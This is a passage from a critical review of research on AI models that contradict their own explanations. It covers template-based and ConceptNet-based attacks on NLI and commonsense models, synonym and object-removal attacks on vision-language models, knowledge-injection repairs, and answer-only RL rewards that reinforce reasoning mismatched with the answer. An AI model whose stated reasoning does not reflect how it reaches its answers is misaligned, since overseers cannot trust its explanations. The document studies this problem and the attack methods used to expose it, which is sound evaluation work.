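
Exact matching makes the search easy to automate, because a program only has to compare strings, but the search finds only the contradictions on its list. If the model had responded to the new snowboarding hypothesis with "Snowboarding is an indoor sport", the search would have discarded the pair, even though this explanation obviously contradicts "Snowboarding is done outside". Jang, Majumder and colleagues, who built a faster attack, point out in *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (2023) that the rules ignore antonyms and that someone has to write new templates by hand for every dataset.

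The matching may have been slightly less exact than the paper describes. Swapping templates turns "The man is not necessarily a prisoner" into "the man is a prisoner", but the published explanation is "*A* man is a prisoner". "Biker and man are different" should become "biker is man", but the published explanation is "A biker is a man". A third pair has a similar discrepancy. The program probably ignored words like "a" and "the", since otherwise a grammatical explanation could rarely match statements like "dog is not animal". But ignoring them also removes the difference between a claim about one man and a claim about men in general, and whether the prisoner pair is contradictory depends partly on that difference.

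The search also never changes the premise, although many of the model's explanations state general facts and could conflict across premises. It depends, too, on the reverse explainer to write a hypothesis that works. These limits suggest that the model can contradict itself in many more ways than the search found. But the doubtful pairs may inflate the 4.51% estimate, so it isn't a strict lower bound. Camburu and colleagues propose training a model to judge whether two explanations conflict, which could help with paraphrases and perhaps with the doubtful pairs.

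### Looking for contradictions by hand

Camburu and colleagues also looked for contradictions by reading the model's explanations, and found none. They began with the first 50 test inputs, which were so varied that two explanations were unlikely to concern the same fact.

They then grouped explanations by topic, choosing three words on which the search had already found contradictions. Camburu gives the details in her thesis. "Woman" appeared in 1,150 of the model's test explanations, and she read 20 of them, chosen at random. "Snowboarding" appeared in 16, and she read them all. "Prisoner" appeared in only one, so she had no others to compare it with.

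These samples are small. Twenty explanations can form 190 pairs, while 1,150 can form about 660,000, so finding no contradiction among the 20 is weak evidence about the rest. The snowboarding group is more informative because it was complete. The model never contradicted itself about snowboarding on the test set, but it did when the search supplied the ordinary hypothesis "The guy is outside". Camburu concludes that the model doesn't contradict itself frequently, which is compatible with the search's result because the search generates new hypotheses specifically to provoke contradictions.

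The last attempt used a kind of sentence pair that had confused other models. In *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018) took sentence pairs that differed in a single word, such as "footbridge" in the premise and "bridge" in the hypothesis, and swapped the two words. When one word is a more general term for the other, the swap can change the correct label, because not every bridge is a footbridge. Three models trained on SNLI labelled 74% to 85% of such pairs correctly before the swap and 53% to 79% after it.

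Camburu and colleagues tried a few pairs of this type on the explaining model, and it handled them well. Given the premise "A bird is above water" and the hypothesis "A swan is above water", it wrote, "Not all birds are a swan." When the two words were swapped, it wrote, "A swan is a bird." For "child" and "toddler", it wrote, "Not every child is a toddler" and, after the swap, "A toddler is a small child." They left open whether a further search could make the model contradict itself about swans or toddlers.

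## The 2023 attack using a knowledge base, and its repair

The 2020 search used templates that fitted only e-SNLI. Jang and colleagues replaced them with rules that don't require new templates for each dataset. The rest of their attack, including the reverse explainer and exact matching, is unchanged. They also tested a repair that appends everyday facts to the model's input.

One contradiction the attack exposed involves the premise "A man is riding his dirt bike through the air in the desert." For the hypothesis "A man is on a motorbike", the model predicted entailment, with the explanation "A dirt bike is a motorbike." For "The man is riding a motorbike", which means almost the same, it predicted contradiction, with the explanation "A dirt bike is not a motorbike."

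### Three rules for contradicting an explanation

Two of the rules use ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge. Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016), in *ConceptNet 5.5*, describe it as a network of over 21 million links between words and phrases, drawn from Wiktionary, crowdsourcing projects, online games and other sources. Each link is a triple, such as (dog, HasA, tail). Two of ConceptNet's 36 core relations, "Antonym" and "DistinctFrom", are useful for writing contradictions.

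The rules are:

- Remove a negation from the explanation, or add one. To keep the grammar intact, the attack adds a negation only to sentences of the form "A is B" or "A has B" and their plurals. This rule produces "A dirt bike is not a motorbike".
- Replace an adjective or adverb with its antonym from ConceptNet. One model explained that a person who is good at sports is considered talented, and later that such a person is considered untalented. The attack replaces only one word at a time, since two replacements could cancel out.
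- Replace the last word, if it is a noun, with an unrelated noun, such as "human" with "plant". The attack leaves other nouns alone because the software that identifies parts of speech sometimes made mistakes in the middle of a sentence.

These rules can also produce false contradictions. ConceptNet lists "man" as an antonym of "person" and "flower" as distinct from "plant", so the noun rule would treat "a rose is a flower" and "a rose is a plant" as contradictory. Jang and colleagues read a random sample of 3,000 detected pairs, found eight bad triples of this kind and excluded them. They also discarded pairs in which both explanations contain a negation, such as "A dog is not a car" and "A dog is not a bike", which are both true.

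Some false contradictions probably remain. Replacing the noun works well when a sentence says what something is, because nothing is both a dog and a cat, but it works less well for other sentences. For example, "the man has a dog" and "the man has a cat" can both be true. One published pair is "a stove heats the room" and "a stove heats the outside", which hardly conflict. Jang and colleagues estimated how many of the new inputs were realistic, but not how many of the remaining pairs are real contradictions.

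### Success rate and hit rate

The attack can find several contradictions for one input, so Jang and colleagues use two measures:

success rate = inputs with at least one detected contradiction ÷ all test inputs

hit rate = detected contradictions ÷ all contradicting statements that the attack tried

On e-SNLI, the attack tried about 88,000 statements against one model and got 1,494 hits, a hit rate of 1.70%. The success rate was 12.88%, or about 1,265 of the 9,824 test inputs. Jang and colleagues had already reduced the counts to allow for unrealistic hypotheses. They read 50 new hypotheses for each model and judged about 81.5% of them natural on average.

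They compared the two attacks on only one model, because the 2020 attack was so slow.

| Dataset and attack | Time | Statements tried | Hits | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, 2020 attack | 10 days | 24 million | 384 | 2.19% |
| e-SNLI, 2023 attack | 40 minutes | 88,000 | 1,494 | 12.88% |
| Cos-E, 2020 attack | 2.5 days | 5 million | 5 | 0.32% |
| Cos-E, 2023 attack | 5 minutes | 11,000 | 13 | 0.95% |

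The new attack was 360 times faster on e-SNLI, mostly because it tried only around nine statements for each explanation, while the old attack tried more than 2,400. Each of its statements was also much more likely to succeed, probably because it differed by only a word or so from a sentence the model had already written, whereas many of the old attack's statements were ungrammatical.

The 12.88% should be compared with this 2.19%, not with the 4.51% that Camburu and colleagues reported for the 2018 model, since that figure counts distinct pairs. On the same model, the old attack failed on at least five out of six of the inputs where the new one succeeded, so its low success rate was weak evidence that the model was consistent.

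### NILE, CAGE and WT5

Jang and colleagues attacked three models:

- NILE, which writes an explanation for every label and then chooses among them.
- CAGE, from Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, in which one language model writes an explanation from a question and its answer choices, and another model uses the explanation to choose an answer.
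- WT5-base, from Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, a version of Google's T5 with about 220 million parameters that writes its label and then an explanation. This is the model in the dirt-bike example and in the comparison of the two attacks.

The Cos-E dataset, also from Rajani and colleagues, consists of commonsense questions, each with three answer choices and a human explanation of the correct answer. For example, one question asks what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The attack on Cos-E keeps the question and the correct answer fixed, and the reverse explainer writes two new wrong answers.

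The rating in the table is the average of human judgements of whether an explanation justifies the answer, from 0 for "no" to 1 for "yes".

| Model and dataset | Rating | Success rate | Inputs with a contradiction | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NILE, e-SNLI | 0.80 | 3.13% | about 307 of 9,824 | 2.27% |
| WT5-base, e-SNLI | 0.76 | 12.88% | about 1,265 of 9,824 | 1.70% |
| CAGE, Cos-E | 0.43 | 0.42% | 4 of 950 | 0.06% |
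| WT5-base, Cos-E | 0.55 | 0.95% | 9 of 950 | 0.12% |

Jang and colleagues conclude that better explanations are not necessarily more consistent, because on Cos-E people rated WT5's explanations higher than CAGE's, yet the attack found more contradictions in WT5's. But it found them on nine questions for WT5 and four for CAGE. If the two models were equally prone to contradictions, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

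Some of these few cases are also doubtful. The paper prints contradictions for three of CAGE's four questions. In the clearest, CAGE's explanation was "the sun produces heat and light", but it became "the sun produces heat and darkness" when "darkness" replaced one of the wrong answers. The second is the stove pair. In the third, the first explanation was that hope is the only thing that would cause you to feel hope, and the second was that hope is the only thing that would cause you to feel fear. The second explanation is absurd, but it doesn't contradict the first.

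The ratings on Cos-E are hard to interpret too. Narang and colleagues had people judge 100 of the dataset's own human explanations, and only 16% were accepted by a majority of raters. In one example, the question is what you fill with ink to print, the answer is "printer", and the explanation is "health complications". CAGE and WT5 both learned from explanations like these.

The e-SNLI results include far more cases, and there the better-rated model has the lower success rate. However, the difference in ratings is small, and that model also has the higher hit rate. A model can have a lower success rate but a higher hit rate if its explanations fit the rules less often, so that the attack has fewer statements to try, or if the hits are concentrated on a few inputs. NILE's low success rate may therefore partly reflect its phrasing.

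This experiment barely tests whether good ratings guarantee consistency, but the modest conclusion that they don't is still plausible. The raters judged one explanation at a time, and an explanation like "A dirt bike is a motorbike" doesn't show what the model will write about the next hypothesis.

### Adding facts to the input

Jang and colleagues noticed that the contradictory explanations usually went against common sense. This suggests a repair: give the model relevant facts along with the input. Their method has four steps:

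1. Find the things mentioned in the context part of the input, such as the dirt bike, the air and the desert.
2. Look up every ConceptNet triple that contains each of them.
3. Score each triple.
4. Take the highest-scoring triple for each thing, turn it into a phrase such as "dirt bike is a motorcycle", and append it to the input after the word "Context:".

The scoring formula comes from Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Fusing Context Into Knowledge Graph for Commonsense Question Answering*:

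score = *w* × *N* ÷ *N*(relation)

Here *w* is ConceptNet's weight for the triple, *N* is the number of triples found, and *N*(relation) is the number of those with the same relation. Suppose a search returns ten triples of weight 1, eight with the relation "RelatedTo" and two with "IsA". Each "RelatedTo" triple scores 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25, and each "IsA" triple scores 10 ÷ 2 = 5. The formula gives rare relations higher scores, which is sensible when the common ones are vague.

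A rare relation isn't always relevant. For the dirt-bike premise, the method chose (dirt bike, IsA, motorcycle), (air, HasA, oxygen) and (desert, MannerOf, leave). The last is about the verb "to desert". ConceptNet usually has a single entry for all of a word's meanings, as Speer and colleagues explain, so the method can easily pick a fact about the wrong one. Xu and colleagues used the score only when ConceptNet had no direct link between the question and the answer. Jang and colleagues' procedure doesn't check for a direct link first, so the facts it chooses may be unrelated to the hypothesis.

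The repair worked in the dirt-bike example. The facts come from the premise, so WT5 received the same three facts with both hypotheses. It now correctly predicted entailment for both and gave the same explanation, "A dirt bike is a motorbike." The explanation is almost the same as the first fact.

The overall effect was smaller. On e-SNLI, the attack's success rate fell from 3.13% to 2.42% for NILE (about 307 inputs to 238) and from 12.88% to 11.45% for WT5 (about 1,265 inputs to 1,125). On Cos-E, CAGE went from four questions to one and WT5 from nine to eight. Jang and colleagues mark WT5's drop of one question on Cos-E as statistically significant but not its drop of 140 inputs on e-SNLI, the opposite of what the counts suggest. After the repair, accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points, and the ratings rose slightly.

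Jang and colleagues also report that the repaired models "defended against" 58% of the inputs on which the attack had succeeded, and that 20% of the remaining contradictions, on average, were new. These figures are hard to reconcile with the success rates. If the attack had succeeded on 100 inputs and the repaired model defended against 58, 42 would remain. If those made up 80% of the new total, the total would be about 53, a fall of nearly half. But NILE's total fell by 23% and WT5's on e-SNLI by 11%. The 58% may be an average over models that weights the handful of Cos-E questions and the hundreds of e-SNLI inputs equally, although even that doesn't seem to explain the full difference. The success rates are probably a better measure of the repair's effect.

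### Fewer contradictions, or harder ones to find?

An input counts as "defended" if the attack found a contradiction for it before the repair and none afterwards. The model may still contradict itself about that input in a way that the three rules can't produce, or in different words, since the attack still requires an exact match.

The repair could lower the success rate without improving consistency if it changed the phrasing of the explanations so that fewer rules applied. This doesn't seem to have happened with WT5 on e-SNLI. After the repair, the attack found contradictions for roughly 1,125 inputs, so it had at least that many hits. Its hit rate was 1.19%, so it must have tried at least 94,000 statements, more than the 88,000 it tried before.

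The attack and the repair both use ConceptNet, so the repair might simply supply the facts that the attack exploits. Jang and colleagues found that only 0.3% of the triples overlapped on e-SNLI and none on Cos-E, which rules out the simplest form of the problem. Testing the repaired models with a different method would be the best check, but the paper reports the 2020 attack only for the unrepaired WT5 and doesn't report any search for contradictions by human readers.

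It is also unclear whether the facts themselves produce the improvement. One premise describes a dog standing near snow and looking at water. For two different hypotheses, NILE had generated the explanations "A dog is not a bird" and "A dog is a bird." After the repair added the facts that snow is related to water and that a dog is distinct from a cat, NILE replaced the false explanation with "A dog looking at water does not imply a bird is near water." Jang and colleagues think the model inferred from the fact about cats that dogs differ from other animals. But almost any change to an input can change a model's output, so this single success can't show whether the model used that fact.

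Jang and colleagues don't report a natural control, which would be to append random facts instead. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, ran this test on several earlier systems that add facts to language models, and random facts generally worked about as well as matched ones. On a task of finding medical terms in text, one model scored 92.5 without added facts, 94.00 with matched facts and 93.89 with random ones. They measured performance on ordinary tasks, so the result may not hold for consistency, and they found that a smaller, cleaner set of facts did help. Still, given these results, an improvement after adding facts is weak evidence that the model used them. Yeh, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE*, later applied a similar repair to questions about images, with facts written by GPT-4o.

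The contradictions that remained after the repair often came with irrelevant appended facts. For a premise about a family with ocean waves lapping at their feet, WT5 generated an explanation for one hypothesis that this implies they are at the beach, and for another that it implies they are not. The appended fact was that feet have fingerprints. NILE generated "Some dogs implies multiple dogs" and "Some dogs implies not many dogs", which the attack counted as a contradiction even though three dogs can be described as both "multiple" and "not many".

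In at least one of the new cases, the added fact may have caused the error. The premise described a collie standing on a sandy area, and the added fact was that sand is related to rock. WT5 first explained that a sandy area is made of sand. Then, for the hypothesis that the collie was standing on stone, it explained that "A sandy area is made of stone."

Appending facts treats each input separately, without comparing explanations. Later work has trained models directly for consistency. In *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024) used language models to write questions related to each explanation and answer them in agreement with it, then trained Meta's LLaMA-2 13B on the results. They measured how often the model's answers to related questions matched what a reader would expect from its explanation, using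 another language model to predict those expectations. The average rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on the four datasets used for training, and from 76.1% to 79.4% on seven others.

This kind of training rewards answers that agree with the model's explanation, whether or not the explanation is true. In Chen and colleagues' illustration, the model explains that sparrows can fly because all birds can, and the matching training example teaches it to answer that penguins can fly too. In practice, average accuracy rose slightly, but when LLaMA-2 wrote its own training examples for one dataset, consistency improved by 4.4% and accuracy fell by 5.4%.

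In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to give general descriptions of its behaviour that match how it responds to separate prompts. In one experiment, the model described how it handles certain kinds of request, and a second model used the description to predict which requests it would refuse. Training raised the accuracy of these predictions from 36% to 92%.

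## Explanations of answers about images

The Husky example from Camburu and colleagues was hypothetical, but in 2025 Yeh and colleagues attacked real models that answer questions about photographs and explain their answers. Their first example is a photograph of a woman skiing in goggles. Asked "Why is the woman wearing goggles?", a model answered that the goggles protect her eyes. When "using" replaced "wearing", it answered "to photograph because the woman is using a camera". A skier can wear goggles and use a camera, so these answers need not conflict, though Yeh and colleagues call them a contradiction. In much of the work on images, researchers likewise find explanations that are false or unstable but seldom check whether two of them conflict.

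### Three datasets

Most of these models learn from human explanations in one of three datasets. VQA-X has about 33,000 questions on 28,000 photographs, and A-OKVQA has about 25,000 questions that also require general knowledge. *e-ViL* (Kayser, Camburu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the largest, e-SNLI-VE, which has over 430,000 examples. SNLI's premises are photo captions, so an earlier dataset, SNLI-VE, had replaced each caption with its photograph and kept the hypothesis and label. *e-ViL* added the explanations from e-SNLI, which people had written about the captions.

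A label that is right for a caption can be wrong for the photograph, which usually contains more information. For the caption "A man and woman getting married" and the hypothesis "A man and woman inside a church", the label was neutral because the caption doesn't mention a place. But another caption of the same photograph describes an "open air wedding", so the photograph contradicts the hypothesis. In a sample checked by hand, 38.6% of the neutral labels were wrong. The error rate for the other two labels was under 1%, because if a caption shows that a hypothesis is true or false, the photograph normally does too.

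Crowd workers relabelled the neutral examples in the validation and test sets, changing 39% of them, and wrote new explanations. The training set was too large to relabel by hand, so Kayser and colleagues used an NLI model to compare each hypothesis with all five captions of its photograph. They removed a neutral example if the captions together strongly suggested another label. This reduced the error rate among neutral labels to 24% in the hand-checked sample, but only to 30% when measured against the new validation labels. Some training examples therefore still teach a model to explain that an image neither supports nor contradicts a hypothesis when in fact it does one or the other.

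Many of the explanations didn't fit the photographs either. Just after the merger, 36% were incorrect and only 42% were both correct and clearly relevant. Some explained that one phrase was a synonym of another, which makes no sense when the premise is a picture. After several filters removed many of the bad ones, raters judged that 82.8% of the explanations justified the label at least weakly, compared with 91.4% for VQA-X. But many VQA-X explanations are trivial. For example, anyone could guess "because she is riding a wave on a surfboard" from the answer "surfing" without looking at the image.

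### One network for the answer and the explanation

Earlier systems used one network to answer the question and another to explain the answer. Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis (2022), in *NLX-GPT*, combined the two. In their model, an image encoder called CLIP turns the photograph into vectors, and a small version of GPT-2 reads these along with the question. It then writes the answer and the explanation as one sequence, such as "yes because the ground is wet and people are using umbrellas". Training minimises

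*L* = −Σ log *p*(word | image, all earlier words)

NLX-GPT uses a single network to write both the answer and the explanation, which Sammani and colleagues argue connects the explanation to the reasoning behind the answer. But the model writes the answer first, so it is in effect a predict-then-explain model. The network may use the same image features for both, but the training only rewards it for imitating human text.

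Sammani and colleagues also tested how well the explanations justify the answers. They gave another language model the question and the explanation, without the image, and had it predict the answer. On VQA-X, it was right 77.8% of the time with NLX-GPT's explanations and 86.4% with human ones. On e-SNLI-VE, the figures were 73.4% and 93.1%. Mismatches between answers and explanations could account for some of the difference, but so could vague explanations.

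### Three faults and contrastive training

Lai, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Faithful Natural Language Explanation Using Multi-Level Contrastive Learning in VQA*, read many of the explanations that NLX-GPT gave for wrong answers. They identified three faults:

- The explanation doesn't lead to the answer, which is a label–explanation mismatch.
- The explanation is false of the image.
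- The model repeats its answer and explanation after a small change that reverses the meaning of the question.

A search for inconsistent pairs would miss the last fault, because a model that gives the same explanation every time never contradicts itself.

Their own model, MCLE, writes the explanation before the answer. It also uses contrastive training, which teaches a network to represent things that belong together similarly and mismatched things differently. For an item *y*, its match *x* and a set of mismatches *m*, the loss is

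−log [ exp(sim(*x*, *y*) ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(sim(*m*, *y*) ÷ τ) ]

Here sim measures similarity and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The loss falls as *y* becomes more similar to its match than to the mismatches. Lai and colleagues apply it in three ways, one for each fault:

- They match the explanation, image and question with the correct answer, against answers taken from other examples.
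- They match the explanation and answer with the correct image, against images that have a similar question but a different answer.
- They match the explanation and answer with the most influential words and objects in the input, against a version that hides them.

Human raters found fewer problems on VQA-X with MCLE than with NLX-GPT. Mismatches fell from 22.2% to 17.1%, explanations that were false of the image from 20.3% to 15.7%, and insensitivity to changed meaning from 9.1% to 7.8%. These gains are modest, and most of them probably came from the contrastive training. MCLE's average rating of 80.8 out of 100 fell to 77.6 without the comparison between images, but only to 79.4 when the model no longer wrote its explanation first.

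Writing the explanation first also doesn't prevent mismatches between the explanation and the answer. One version of MCLE, trained without the comparison between answers, explained that a tree had lots of leaves and then answered that the trees were bare. MCLE's answer doesn't have to follow from its explanation because the model has access to the image and question when it writes the answer, whereas the 2018 explain-then-predict model derived its label from the explanation alone.

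NLX-GPT and MCLE both use versions of GPT-2, so their error rates are now mainly of historical interest.

### Attacks on the question and the image

Yeh and colleagues attacked the same kind of small GPT-2 model. Their attack on the question has four steps:

1. A language model proposes replacements for words in the question.
2. The attack ranks the resulting questions by how fluent they are.
3. A sentence encoder converts each new question and the original into vectors. The attack discards any new question whose cosine similarity to the original is below 0.8.
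4. The model under attack receives the same image with a remaining question.

One photograph shows people in costume, and the original question is "Is this at an event?" When the researchers replaced "event" with "invitational", the model answered no, explaining that "There are no people in the picture." When they used an ungrammatical plural, "Is this at an events?", it answered yes, explaining that people were "dressed up and talking on cell phones". The two explanations contradict each other about whether the photograph contains people.

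The changed answer is less clearly an error. An invitational is usually a competition for invited entrants, so "no" may be correct for a gathering of people in costume. A similarity of 0.8 evidently doesn't guarantee that the question keeps its meaning. In another example, "neat" replaced "clean" in a question about a room. The model still answered yes and gave the explanation "There is a toilet and a sink", which is irrelevant but contradicts nothing.

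The attack on the image removes an object:

1. It lists the objects that human annotators have marked in the photograph, using 80 categories.
2. It maps the words of the question, the correct answer and the human explanation to these categories, so that "taxi" counts as a car, for example.
3. It selects an object that appears in the photograph and the human explanation but not in the question or answer.
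4. An image generator erases the object and fills the gap to match the surroundings, which is called inpainting.
5. The model receives the edited image with the original question.

One example asked "Is this an old photo?" about a colour photograph. The model answered no because "The man is wearing modern clothing." After the attack erased the man, the model still answered no, but its explanation was "It is in black and white." This is false, and if true would be a reason to answer yes. In another example, the model relied on a dog in the water to answer that a pond wasn't the ocean. Without the dog, it answered that the pond was the ocean because "There are large, green trees and a lake." Both are label–explanation mismatches, but neither new explanation contradicts the one it replaced, and the two explanations in each example describe different images anyway.

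### What the scores count

Yeh and colleagues compared object removal with two existing attacks, DR and SSP, which add noise to the image but leave every object in place. The ratings below cover only explanations for correct answers.

| Dataset and attack | Correctness | Detail | Context | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-X, DR noise | 3.03 | 1.97 | 3.26 | 74.1% |
| VQA-X, SSP noise | 2.98 | 1.97 | 3.19 | 72.6% |
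| VQA-X, object removal | 2.39 | 1.77 | 2.57 | 70.1% |
| A-OKVQA, DR noise | 3.09 | 2.17 | 3.44 | 36.8% |
| A-OKVQA, SSP noise | 3.00 | 2.05 | 3.36 | 38.7% |
| A-OKVQA, object removal | 2.72 | 1.89 | 3.04 | 33.3% |

With the synonym attack, accuracy was 67.2% on VQA-X and 31.7% on A-OKVQA. The tables compare the attacks with each other but give no scores for unaltered inputs, so they don't show how much each attack lowered performance.

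None of these scores counts contradictions. The ratings follow a video benchmark in which a language model compares each response with a reference. Yeh and colleagues also report automatic scores such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences that an explanation shares with a human one. But an equally good explanation can share few words with the human one. Kayser and colleagues give the example of a girl who looks happy. One explanation might mention her big smile and another the goal her team has just scored, and both would be correct. Contradictory sentences can also share nearly all their words, as "there are people in the picture" and "there are no people in the picture" do.

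Human ratings can also rank models differently from automatic scores. Plüster, Ambsdorf and colleagues (2022) tested a model called OFA-X on e-SNLI-VE in *Harnessing the Power of Multi-task Pre-training for Ground-truth-level Natural Language Explanations*. OFA-X scored 18.6 on METEOR, another measure of overlap with human text, below an older model's 19.6. But people gave its explanations an average rating of 85.7, compared with 68.9 for the older model's explanations and 85.0 for the human ones.

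The comparison is especially unfair for object removal, because the attack deliberately removes something that the human explanation mentions. Once the man is gone from the photograph, a good model should stop mentioning his clothes, but it could lose points for this because its explanation becomes less like the reference. The noise attacks leave the man in place, so the reference remains accurate for them.

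The fall in answer accuracy is better evidence, because the attack avoids removing objects that the question or answer mentions. Accuracy was 2.5 to 5.4 points lower after object removal than after noise. Some changed answers may still be reasonable. For example, if people in costume are the only sign of an event, a model should probably change its answer once they are gone.

The published examples still show that a near-synonym can make a model wrongly output that there are no people in a photograph, and that removing one object can make it generate made-up details about the rest. But they don't show how often either happens.

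### A repair with added knowledge

The repair resembles Jang and colleagues' repair for text. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes a short statement about the concepts in the question. Yeh and colleagues append this statement to the question and retrain the question-answering model on the longer inputs. For the photograph of people in costume, the statement was that events are organised gatherings of people for specific purposes. The question-answering model then answered yes to the "invitational" question and gave the explanation "There are people dressed up."

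Yeh and colleagues report that the added knowledge improved the explanation scores, which have the problems already described. The statements also seem to come from the original question rather than the altered one. For the altered word "invitational", the statement defined events, and for "neat", it defined cleanliness. The repair may therefore work partly by revealing which word the attack had replaced, which a deployed system wouldn't know. Some statements were useless. For a question about whether a dress had sleeves, one mentioned a dress that became famous in 2015 because people disagreed about its colours.

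### Does the order change the answer?

The attacks compare explanations for different inputs. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision–Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* instead keeps the input fixed and changes whether the model writes its answer or its explanation first. Liang, Rippe and colleagues, from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and the University of Oldenburg, used this method on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B to test whether explanations are causally tied to answers within a single response. Their consistency score is the share of inputs for which both orders led to the same answer.

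The table shows some results from before any extra training. The figures for e-SNLI-VE are F1 scores for the contradiction label, which fall both when a model misses contradictions and when it reports false ones. The other figures are accuracies. In Winoground, the model has to match photographs to captions that use the same words in different orders.

| Model and task | Answer first | Explanation first | Consistency |
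|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, A-OKVQA (easy questions) | 87.8 | 86.2 | 91.5 |
| Qwen, e-SNLI-VE (contradiction) | 52.1 | 79.2 | 58.1 |
| LLaVA, e-SNLI-VE (contradiction) | 75.6 | 62.4 | 63.5 |
| LLaVA, Winoground (second caption) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 98.7 |

Liang and colleagues argue that the order should hardly matter if explanations reflect the model's reasoning, and that large differences mean the explanations aren't causally grounded. The opposite inference seems at least as reasonable. An explanation can influence the answer only if the model writes it first, so if it has an influence, moving it to the front should change some answers, as it did for Qwen on contradictions. If the order makes no difference, the explanation may have had no effect. LLaVA's 98.7% on Winoground illustrates this, because the model chose the first photograph almost every time, whatever the caption.

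The score also depends only on two answers, not on the content of the explanations, so it can't detect mismatches between an answer and its explanation. After training on explanations, Qwen's consistency on contradictions rose to 93.5%, and LLaVA's answers became more consistent on most tasks too. But in one response about orange vehicles at an airport, LLaVA gave the correct answer, "air traffic", and then explained that the vehicles were shuttles for passengers. "Shuttle" and "passengers" were two of the other options.

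### Tests on newer models

Two tests from September 2026 use newer models. Both change the image, so they check for explanations that are unfaithful or that misdescribe the image, rather than for pairs of inconsistent explanations.

The closest to the object-removal attack is *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026). The researchers used an image editor to remove one object in each of 5,307 examples from A-OKVQA and SNLI-VE, and tested eight open models, including Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-38B. They don't compare explanations with a human reference. Instead, they measure how much the removal changed the probabilities of the possible answers:

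shift = ½ Σ |*p*(answer, before) − *p*(answer, after)|

The shift is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the probability moved entirely to other answers. If explanations mention what matters to the answer, they should mention an object more often when removing it causes a large shift. The test score is the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanations mention the object.

The correlations were positive but weak, averaging 0.303 on A-OKVQA and 0.264 on SNLI-VE when the models answered first, and 0.200 and 0.129 when they reasoned first. Answering first led to a higher correlation for every model on both datasets. This is surprising, since only reasoning written before the answer can influence it. The researchers bypassed the models' built-in reasoning modes where they could, so the result may not extend to reasoning learned through reinforcement learning.

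Part of the gap may be noise. The researchers had the editor redraw 500 photographs without removing anything, and Qwen3.5-9B's probabilities still shifted by an average of 0.079 when it reasoned first and 0.035 when it answered first. This extra variation would weaken the correlation even if the reasoning were no less faithful. Redrawing alone also changed 3.6% of the model's answers in the answer-first condition, compared with 9.4% for real removals. Yeh and colleagues report no such control, so editing artefacts may explain some of the accuracy they attribute to missing objects.

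In *EDCT-Bench*, Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026) check each new response against the edit instead of an outdated human reference. They ask a model to explain its answer, pick up to two visual details that the explanation cites, and have an image editor change them. Then they ask the question again, and a judge model checks whether the new answer and explanation both fit the edited image. In one example, a model cited the strings of a racket, and the editor replaced them with a solid surface. The model kept its answer and still cited the strings, so it failed.

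A model can pass without changing its answer, as long as its new explanation doesn't cite what was removed. If it recognised a car by its headlights, tyres and windshield, the tyres and windshield are still enough evidence once the headlights are gone. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the method, has the judge treat an unchanged answer as a sign of inconsistency. This would penalise some correct responses.

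Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.60 out of 1 on 300 questions about everyday scenes, driving and spatial relations, the highest of six models. The other five scored between 0.44 and 0.57. After the first edit, 71% of Gemini's answers fitted the new image, but only 61% of its explanations did. The automatic score matched the human verdict in 83 of the 88 cases where two annotators agreed. However, the choice of judge affected the results, and Gemini's score fell to 0.54 when GPT-5.2 replaced the original judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025, so stronger models may do better now.

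## Vision-language models whose reasoning contradicts their final answer

*CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples of label–explanation mismatch. In one, a vision-language model was asked whether a traffic cone or a trailer was closer to the camera in a photograph. It wrote that the cone looked smaller and was therefore farther away, and concluded that the trailer was closer. It then answered "traffic cone", which was correct.

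NLX-GPT and MCLE learned to explain their answers by imitating human explanations. Newer models write longer reasoning before the answer, and developers usually improve them with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's responses, often based only on the answer. Several research groups have found that mismatches between the reasoning and the answer become more common during this kind of training.

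### Rewarding only the answer

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the standard reward. A response earns an accuracy reward if its final answer is correct and a format reward if the reasoning and the answer are in the right places. Neither reward scores the reasoning itself. DeepSeek chose not to score it with another neural network because models in training tend to exploit such a network's errors.

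The usual training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO):

1. The model writes a group of responses to the same question, typically five to eight.
2. A program gives each response a reward *r*.
3. Each response gets an advantage, (*r* − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.
4. Training makes every word of a response more likely if its advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

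Older methods need a second network to estimate how good a typical response would be. GRPO uses the group's scores instead (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). GRPO usually includes a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

Suppose the model writes five responses to the question about the cone, and only one has the right answer.

| Response | Reasoning | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
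|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | right | 1 | +2 |
| B | right | wrong | 0 | −0.5 |
| C, D and E | wrong | wrong | 0 | −0.5 |

The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. If all five responses follow the format, the format reward adds the same amount to each and cancels out. Training makes A's wrong reasoning more likely and B's right reasoning less likely. B gets the same penalty as the three responses that got everything wrong. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that both effects make the reasoning less consistent with the answer, because training suppresses sound reasoning and reinforces shortcuts such as favouring a particular option letter.

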